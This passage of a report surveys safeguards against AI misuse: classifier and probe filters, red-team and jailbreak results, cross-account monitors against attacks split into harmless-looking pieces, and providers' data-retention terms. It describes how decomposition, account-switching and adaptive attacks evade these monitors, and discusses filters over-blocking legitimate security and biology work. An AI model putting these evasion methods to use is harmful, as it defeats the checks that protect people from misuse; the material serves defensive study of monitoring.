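| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

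The design in the last row is Constitutional Classifiers++. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Averaging the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two text classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them helped less.

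The probe has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because half of its labels are "harmful". Anthropic instead gave most of the training weight to the tokens that the probe already scored highest, so harmless openings count for little. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, which keeps one odd word from blocking a reply.

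Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. During a month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It cost about one-fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone.

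These are good results, but some of the comparisons overstate the new system's improvement. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the original design, so the new system reduces compute about 29-fold relative to the original. The probe and the second stage contributed little to the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Anthropic's own rebuild of the original two-classifier design refused only 0.073%. The new system refuses slightly more than the two designs immediately before it.

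In the phrase "no universal jailbreak", "universal" means working on all eight questions, but the paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently works on a majority of them. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on six or seven, so the red-teamers arguably did find a universal jailbreak by the looser definition.

The counts of vulnerabilities are also small. At the original design's rate of discovery, testers would expect to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms partway through. The new system is probably more robust than the old one, but the red-teaming doesn't establish by how much.

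A filter can still be unsafe after a red team fails to break it. If equally skilled people found a complete universal jailbreak once every 580 hours on average, a 1,736-hour campaign would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. More skilled people may need far less time. Anthropic's bounty hunters found no complete universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

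### Reflection AI's probe for hacking

Cunningham and colleagues used their probe mainly to decide what a larger classifier should read. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked whether a probe could filter requests without a larger classifier. They work at Reflection AI and built their probe to detect users of its model Beam who want help with hacking.

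Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, tiny for a language model, and keeps a running summary of the conversation so that earlier messages affect the current score. The bigger change was in the labels. They divided long sessions, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, into chunks that each hold one request, action or explanation. A language model then labelled each chunk harmful or harmless by answering a series of policy questions. The probe trained on more than a million of these chunks, and because each had its own label, it learned where in a session the harm occurs.

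In test sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk's text and rated its harmfulness, detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions.

The probe was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 was given a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't show that activations are a better source of evidence than text. A text classifier trained on the same million chunks would be a fairer comparison.

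Results were more mixed in other tests. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests about security, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. When Alfano and colleagues considered only strict settings with few false alarms, all three text monitors they tried did better than the probe.

The probe's 5% false alarm rate, which would make a coding assistant maddening to use, was measured on validation sessions that were harmless but deliberately difficult. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, or about 18. Kimi K3, the text monitor, flagged only one, though it judged each session as a whole while the probe could raise a false alarm at every token. A provider that cares most about not interrupting programmers might still prefer the text monitor.

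Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam's existing safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. The attacker had no feedback from the probe during these attempts, so the replay can't show what would happen once attackers started testing against it.

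Probes are supposed to have a clear speed advantage, and the paper's headline figure is a 0.6% loss of throughput, the amount of text the servers produce per second, with 64 simultaneous users. Reflection AI got this result by running the probe on a fifth graphics processor alongside the four that ran Beam, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four, throughput fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few users would notice the extra tenth of a second, but it shows that even very little arithmetic can cause some delay.

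### Probes for Gemini, and very long inputs

Google DeepMind had already tested probes, also for hacking requests, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used the findings when it put probes into public Gemini products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on harder material, including inputs of up to a million tokens, conversations that gradually turned harmful, and attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

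| | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

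The simplest probe averages its score over the whole input, and it missed almost every attack in long inputs. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token input, so it hardly changes the average. The selected probe uses the highest score in any run of ten tokens. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer input has more places where a harmless passage might score high. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

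A filter can therefore perform very well on the short prompts in a typical test set and still be useless on an entire code repository. Training on long inputs also fixed the problem but made training 22 times more expensive.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those it scores above an upper one. Flash classifies the rest, which are the least certain 8% of prompts. An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless therefore passes without reaching Flash. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

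### Filters meant for chats and used on agents

A change in subject can reduce a filter's accuracy as much as a change in length. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's downloadable content-safety classifier, on two sets of examples from AI agents. On a small set of actions written for the test, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. The second set came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that includes injected instructions, which are commands an attacker hides in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 54% of the injected instructions and 10% of the harmless tasks.

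Llama Guard was built to recognise harmful content, and an injected instruction may contain none. "Send this file to the following address" is an ordinary request if it comes from the user. Detecting the injection requires knowing who gave the instruction, but in this test the filter received only the instruction itself. The benchmark has just 35 injected instructions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

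Filters built specifically to detect attacks on language models don't always do better. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared commercial and open filters. In two of its test sets, PIGuard and two versions of Prompt Guard each caught under 7% of the attacks. Lakera Guard caught 92% and LLM Guard 52%, but they also flagged 41% to 64% of the harmless prompts in those sets.

Ray also measured how heavy blocking affects an agent's work. In 949 runs, a small model that checked every proposed action cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% by blocking 78% of all actions, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 25.4% to 18.0%. On office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the filter, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

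### How long experts need

The best independent evidence on filters in public use comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff try to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute still found a way past every system it tested.

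Davies, who leads the institute's red team, attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, such as adding separate classifiers, and found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. A provider's strongest result is also a poor guide to how well its other rules hold up. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, which the developer had concentrated on preventing, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

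More recent results are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team got hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these times suggest. For one series of tests on its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute versions of the model with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes, and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. But if someone publishes a method, others can use it within minutes without repeating the work, until the provider fixes the filter.

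According to The Star, the team used software to send thousands of prompts to one AI system before one succeeded. A provider that keeps logs could notice the failed attempts in such an automated attack long before the first success.

Developers' own figures are consistent with the institute's, but they are harder to check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure counts only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers, including some that read activations, which may block a request that the model accepts.

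People can also disagree about whether a filter has failed. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, a security researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. A prompt that gets an odd or rude answer from the model may not involve the subjects the classifiers cover. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It rates a method on how much it helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A method that gets the model to find a famous old software flaw scores zero, since any scanner can find that flaw.

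### Who gets blocked by mistake

A filter that refuses 0.05% of all requests can refuse a much larger share of one group's requests. If biologists sent 1% of a service's requests and received all of its refusals, the filter would refuse 5% of their requests and none from other customers. Real refusals are unlikely to be that concentrated, but the tests do show errors clustering in particular subjects. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

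This is partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as much weight as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They reasoned that occasional blocks are acceptable on questions that look like attacks. This is a sensible choice for a company with millions of users, but security researchers who ask such questions all day will find the blocks less acceptable.

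Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use" and benign uses. Dual use means work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block all requests in the first two groups. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, so the filter blocks even testers with a signed contract. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group and some benign requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

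Some of the distinctions would be hard to make from the text alone. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, but debugging malware is prohibited, and both may start with the same file and the question "why does this crash?" Biologists also face difficulty, because most of their questions go to the weaker model.

More training on text will remove some of these mistakes, but not the ones where a professional and a criminal would send the same words. Anthropic therefore expects to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

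## Controlled tests of monitoring across requests and accounts

When a professional and a criminal send the same words, their earlier requests may tell them apart, if the provider still has a record of those requests. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the difference formally. A filter without memory computes

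C(x_t),

where x_t is the latest request and C is 1 to block it or 0 to allow it. A monitor with memory computes

C_s(x_t, S_{t−1}),

where S_{t−1} is whatever it has stored up to that point. It then updates the record by a rule U that the provider chooses, so that S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t). The record starts empty.

Suppose a new customer sends the same request today as the account in the earlier example, which had asked forty questions about different companies' servers. C must treat the two accounts alike, and C_s can treat them differently only if their histories left different records. If the provider has deleted whatever distinguished them, even a better model can't recover it. Any rule that depends on earlier requests therefore requires the provider to store something about those requests.

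Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* goes further, stating that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time" to correlate it across time and accounts. The formal argument shows only that some record is necessary, not how long to keep it or whether it must include conversation text.

### How small the record can be

In the earlier repeated-attempt calculation, the rule that closes an account at its first flag requires storing only one bit per account. Closing the account at its third flag instead takes two bits. Counting flags doesn't help if someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, because no single request raises a flag.

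*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a record that is only slightly larger. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the replies and writes a row of ones and zeros showing which components the user obtained. The monitor merges this row into the user's record, where a one never changes back to a zero. If an attack needs three components and a user gets the first in March and the third in April, the rows 100 and 001 combine into 101. The monitor flags the user when the record covers a set fraction of any attack's list. A record of 200 components would take 25 bytes per user, about the size of four or five words.

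The test used 336 cases, balanced between harmful and harmless. Judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Giving the judge a user's 20 most suspicious messages raised that to 72.0%, and the checklist caught 75.0%. The three-point difference is about five attacks, so the checklist did roughly as well as the stored messages. That is a good result for a 25-byte checklist, but the attacks came from only two scenarios and always from a single user ID.

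The checklist's main weakness is that somebody has to write it in advance. A provider that has kept the text of May's conversations can search them for a new kind of attack it learns about in June, but a row of ones and zeros from May records only the components on May's list.

A record can also consist of embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that related texts get similar lists. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that stores two embeddings of each request and its decision on that request, but nothing about who sent it. They trained one of the embedding models to give similar lists to parts of the same harmful task, even if the parts seem unrelated. The monitor blocks a new request that is too close to an earlier one, unless it nearly repeats a request the monitor has already allowed.

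In tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came, on average, between the second and third request, so an attacker could still get some answers before the interruption.

Embeddings take up more space than a checklist. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about 6 million of them, so a service with a million requests a day would fill it in six days. By merging similar entries and deleting those that had gone longest without a match, Sun and colleagues kept only one entry for every four requests with little loss of accuracy. They also consider indefinite storage a breach of privacy principles. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI is testing a design that would give the company even less information,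 a narrow safety signal without the content.

### Thirty requests from one account

Other monitors keep some of the text so that a language model can judge several requests together. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested one that works on one account at a time.

Brown and colleagues first had to build their own benchmark. Weak downloadable models could already answer the questions in many existing safety tests, so those tests couldn't show whether a stronger model had helped anyone. Other tests were difficult enough, but safety-trained models answered their questions freely, so an attacker had no refusals to get around. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 harmful multiple-choice questions. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to give it, and weaker models usually got it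 wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 refused almost all of the biology questions when asked them directly, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%. A weak model that sent GPT-5 harmless-looking parts of each question and combined the answers got 50.6% right. Some of those were presumably lucky guesses, but the improvement over the best jailbreak method is much too large for luck to explain.

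The parts were also hard to recognise one at a time. Brown and colleagues measured this with a statistic called AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the parts, and 0.76 after extra training on examples of this kind of attack.

The account-level monitor stores up to 30 requests per user, keeping those with the highest harm scores regardless of age. Each time the user sends a new request, a language model reads the stored requests together and labels the user harmful or benign. If it labels the user harmful, the service refuses everything the user sends afterwards.

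Brown and colleagues tested monitoring across requests on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard as judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, which suggests that a judge needs to be fairly capable to use a history. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still raise its false positive rate significantly.

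An AUC of 0.86 means if you pick one harmful and one innocent user at random, the monitor will rank the innocent one as more suspicious about one time in seven. Since harmful users are rare, a provider could use such a ranking to choose which accounts to examine more closely, but not to close accounts automatically.

### Many accounts at once

The account-level monitor cannot combine the parts of a task if an attacker sends each part from a different account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) therefore built a cross-request monitor that groups requests by content, regardless of who sent them. It handles each request in four steps.

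1. A language model reads the current conversation and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. Another model computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster, a group of similar earlier conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps the text of suspicious conversations, with their scores and session identifiers.
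4. If the new score is high but too low for outright refusal, or if enough suspicious conversations from different sessions have built up in the cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. It then allows or refuses the request.

The monitor stays fast because it compares each new conversation with clusters of earlier ones. If a million earlier conversations fall into a thousand clusters, a new one needs a thousand comparisons instead of a million. The final judging step is slow, but few requests reach it, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. A provider could use a stronger model for that step. In these tests the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, did both the first scoring and the final judging, so the improvement came from the extra evidence and not from a better judge.

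Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks that spread one hacking task over many accounts. A model that could solve none of the tasks alone solved 37% to 40% of them this way. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. For the main comparison, the team hid the attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, which they took from records of coding assistants and web-browsing agents.

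| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-request | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-request | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-request | 85.0% | 4.30% |

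An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it. The repeated rows for the heavier traffic show the same monitors at stricter and looser settings. At the looser setting, the cross-request monitor caught the same number of attacks while refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

In the heavier traffic, it also caught attacks earlier, after about 25 harmful steps compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. Part of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching them faster, because a missed attack counts at its full length.

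The advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. Catching about 85% of attacks required refusing around 3% of harmless conversations in the lighter traffic and 4.3% in the heavier. Brown and colleagues tested ratios of harmless traffic to attacks only up to 100 to 1, and attacks are likely to make up a far smaller share of a public service's traffic.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. To the team's surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same prompt when they switch accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, whereas within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This is probably the study's best evidence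 that conversations that appear to come from other people contain information missing from the current one.

Sabolić and colleagues tested prototype monitors of this kind against automated jailbreak searches. Using memory, the monitors stopped the unmodified attacks almost completely, but adapted attacks defeated them.

### False alarms in simulated and real traffic

Simulated traffic is well suited to comparing two monitors. Brown and colleagues ran both monitors on the same kind of traffic and with the same underlying model, so the stored record most likely explains the difference in results. The percentages are much less likely than the comparison to hold on a real service.

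A false positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 wrongly refused conversations a day on a service with a million harmless ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of queries in live use. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a conversation contains many queries and Brown and colleagues used a deliberately strict policy, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a nearly thirtyfold gap. If harmful conversations were as rare as harmful requests in the earlier billion-request example, only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct, compared with one in 57 in that example.

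Sabolić and colleagues used real prompts from public collections of chats to measure more directly how much memory increases false alarms. Their monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the same filter without memory. Once the judge finds a cluster harmful, the monitor refuses every later question that falls into it, whoever asks. A single mistake can therefore shut out everyone who asks about the same subject, rather than denying one customer one answer as an ordinary filter's mistake would. Sabolić and colleagues had not tuned the judge to reduce false alarms, so a provider could probably block fewer harmless requests.

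The choice of harmless traffic matters at least as much as the amount. Brown and colleagues' harmless traffic came mostly from agents fixing software bugs or filling in web forms, which don't look much like attackers. A real service also has penetration testers, security students and people repairing their own servers, whose work can look more like an attack.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 91 test attacks from 365 small pieces of code, then collected 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same pieces. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, neither their adaptation of the clustering monitor nor TwinGate, which the same lead author had designed, stopped any attacks. On kinds of task new to the monitors, every monitor that kept within the limits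 let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

Real traffic presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, but public data can't show where. Sun and colleagues point out that no public collection of chats reliably shows which accounts belong together or who combines the answers. Only providers can find out, and they would need their logs to do it.

### Accounts, payments and identity checks

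The monitors in that test would have failed even with better analysis of the text. Suppose an attacker and 99 other customers request the same piece of code this month, all from new accounts. Nothing in the requests shows which one is the attacker's, so the provider would have to block half of them to have an even chance of blocking that one.

Sun and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's requests from the harmless ones, the attacker's chance of success is at least

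1 − B/D,

where B is the number of harmless requests that the provider is willing to block, on average, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the example D is 99, so blocking 49.5 harmless requests on average leaves the attacker a 50% chance. The provider does best by blocking whichever piece the fewest innocent people want, since an attacker who lacks one piece cannot finish.

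A monitor can stop attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests if the provider recognises returning customers. Sun and colleagues calculated what an ideal monitor could do if it knew exactly which piece of code each request would supply. If every harmless request came from an account the provider did not recognise, the monitor had to block 17.54% of the harmless requests for the same pieces of code to stop all the attacks. If the innocent users returned under recognised accounts and the attacker's account was new, the figure fell to 0.80%, because the monitor could let the recognised accounts through and block the new one.

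The benefit depends on limiting retries. When blocks were capped at 1% and everyone could retry, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. A provider therefore also has to make it hard to open new accounts or try again.

In their account-level study, Brown and colleagues assumed that a provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable identity. They also discussed attackers who switch accounts, which takes time, usually requires another payment method or verification step, and may itself look odd. They suggest that providers could use stronger identity or payment checks, perhaps building on the know-your-customer rules that already apply to banks. They cite the response to the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which included banning accounts, as evidence that account-level enforcement can work against capable attackers.

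The protection can be measured by how much an attacker would have to pay to get around it. If each new account cost $20, the 500 accounts in the earlier calculation would cost $10,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not an intelligence service. Isak and Dressman note that payment methods, device fingerprints (technical details that identify a machine) and internet addresses are harder to vary across accounts than user IDs. A monitor could track evidence by one of these instead of by account name.

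Linking too many requests together also causes errors. A company may serve thousands of its own users through one API account, and a monitor that combines all of that account's requests could mistake unrelated users' requests for parts of a single attack. The same error could occur on a smaller scale among people who share an office connection.

Identity checks also reduce privacy, because a provider that has checked a customer's passport can link their name to every question it has stored from them. Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as one alternative, which would let a customer prove something relevant, such as having only one account, without revealing who they are.

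Providers still need to monitor traffic from verified accounts, because attackers steal them. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials taken from business customers. A thief with stolen credentials passes every identity and payment check, and a change in the account's behavior may be the provider's only sign of the theft.

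## What providers store, for how long, and who may read it

A provider stores conversations either to look for misuse or to make a feature work. For example, ChatGPT can't show someone last month's chat unless OpenAI has kept it. In its terms for API customers, OpenAI calls the data it keeps to catch misuse "abuse monitoring logs" and the data it keeps for features "application state". A customer can sometimes turn off one kind of storage without turning off the other.

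A provider may store a conversation for one purpose and let staff read it for another. OpenAI keeps saved ChatGPT conversations so that users can return to them, but it also lets authorised staff open them to investigate abuse.

### The terms for each product

For personal accounts, the main documents are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google published a newer version of its notice on 26 October 2026, so the figures from 5 May may have changed.

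Providers' documents on data retention for companies and developers include Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*, and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, reports that OpenAI's staff may read business data only under certain conditions. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes an update to OpenAI's business terms on 28 May 2026.

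| Product and date of terms | What the provider stores, and for how long | What can extend this | Who may read it | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: personal ChatGPT (undated) | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Security or legal obligations | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement | Yes, unless the user opts out |
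| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business and Enterprise (2026) | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; Enterprise owners can set a period of 90 days or more | Legal duties; protecting OpenAI's services or other people from harm | The customer's administrators; OpenAI staff under certain conditions | Not by default |
| OpenAI: API (autumn 2026) | Safety logs up to 30 days; feature data from minutes to indefinitely | Legal duties; protecting OpenAI's services or other people from harm | OpenAI staff under certain conditions | Only if the customer opts in |
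| Anthropic: personal Claude (undated) | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | Flags: 2 years for text, 7 for safety scores; legal duties | Designated safety staff; a few training staff if the user allows training | If the user allows it |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work and Enterprise (June 2026) | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; Enterprise owners can set a period of 30 days or more | Flags: 2 years for text, 7 for safety scores; legal duties | Not specified in the retention terms | Not without permission |
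| Anthropic: API (November 2026) | No conversation text by default; 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Flags: 2 years for text, 7 for safety scores; legal duties; some features | For Fable and Mythos, a small set of approved reviewers | Not without permission |
| Google: personal Gemini app (May 2026) | Chats for 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or if saving is off | Human review: up to 3 years; security or legal needs | Google's reviewers and contractors, for quality and safety | Yes, if saving is on |
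| Google Cloud: ordinary models (undated) | Flagged prompts up to 90 days | Other storage that the customer must act to avoid | Authorised Google employees | Not without permission |

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether it stores ordinary API traffic. The business help page from June describes deletion within 30 days, but according to the more recent developer documentation, the company doesn't retain conversation text by default.

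Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately, but a file saved separately to the user's library stays until the user deletes it too. A court can also order a provider to keep deleted chats, as happened with OpenAI.

Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it, which protects privacy but means the user can't access or delete that copy. The text may still identify a user who typed their name or described an unusual illness.

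When a user turns off Google's Keep Activity setting, Google keeps chats for 72 hours, the shortest period in the table for a personal account. If someone sent one harmful request a week, the ordinary chat store would never hold two of them at once, so a monitor that relied on it would miss slow misuse. Google can keep some data longer to prevent abuse, and reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons when the setting is off.

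For its ordinary models on Google Cloud, Google keeps prompts that its systems have flagged, whereas OpenAI's API logs cover all use by default. Google therefore stores far less from innocent customers, but it cannot go back and find what the filter missed. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, a 30-day log held about 300 harmful requests that had got past the filter, none of which would appear in a log of flagged prompts, however long Google kept it.

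Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging. It has stricter rules for what it calls "Advanced AI", which includes Claude Fable and Mythos, and warns that zero data retention (ZDR) may not be possible with some of those features. Google also sells Gemini directly to developers, and its *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans and manual checks for that service. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rules out using paying customers' prompts to improve its products.

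Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). If a company with ZDR sends a million requests a month and classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of them, Anthropic could eventually hold about 12,000 of the company's harmless exchanges (500 a month for 24 months). Anthropic can also keep the classifier scores for five years after the text is gone, when nobody could reread a conversation to see whether the flag was a mistake.

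Anthropic may also use flagged chats from personal accounts to train its safety systems, apparently even if the user hasn't agreed to let their chats be used to train Claude. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes this separate use.

Employees may have more reason to worry about their employer than about the provider. ConductAtlas describes a May 2026 update under which a company's ChatGPT administrators can view, export and delete any employee's conversations. An employee who asks about a medical problem from a work account is therefore trusting the company's IT department, as well as OpenAI, with that information.

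### OpenAI's controls for API customers

If a company uses OpenAI's API to summarise patients' letters for doctors, OpenAI may by default keep the letters and summaries in its safety log for up to 30 days, along with data derived from them, such as classifier scores.

The company can apply for either of two stricter settings, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. Both keep the letters and summaries out of the safety log, and both make the company responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves every feature available, including those that store text. ZDR makes OpenAI's two main text interfaces ignore any instruction to store a reply.

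ZDR doesn't cover everything the company might do. If the company uploads the letters to OpenAI's file store, they stay there until the company deletes them. OpenAI keeps objects made with the older Assistants interface until the customer deletes them, and then for another 30 days. It keeps background replies for about 10 minutes so that the customer's program can collect them, generated audio for an hour, and cached calculations for up to 24 hours.

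Anthropic's version of ZDR has similar gaps. Anthropic stores batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days, and its API lets ZDR customers submit them. A programmer could therefore cause Anthropic to store patients' letters by changing a few lines of code, even if no one at the programmer's company had decided to give up ZDR.

"Zero" also refers to text, not to safety scores. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers. OpenAI probably does too, since its settings exclude "customer content" and it lists classifier outputs separately. A provider can therefore count a ZDR customer's flags and close the account at the third, as in the earlier example, without storing any of the text.

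Under its Safety Retention rule, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's use of the model and have people read it. Retention of the customer's other traffic doesn't change.

OpenAI promises written notice before it does this. The notice is fair to an honest business customer with a few dangerous users, but it gives a customer that is itself planning an attack time to switch to another provider. OpenAI's other option, Private Safety Processing, relies on automated checks and normally keeps staff from reading the text.

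### Images that OpenAI keeps even under ZDR

OpenAI scans images and files sent to its main interfaces for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, regardless of the customer's privacy setting.

The likely reason is a US federal law, section 2258A of title 18, which requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The provider must then preserve the reported material for a year, which it couldn't do if it had deleted the image under ZDR.

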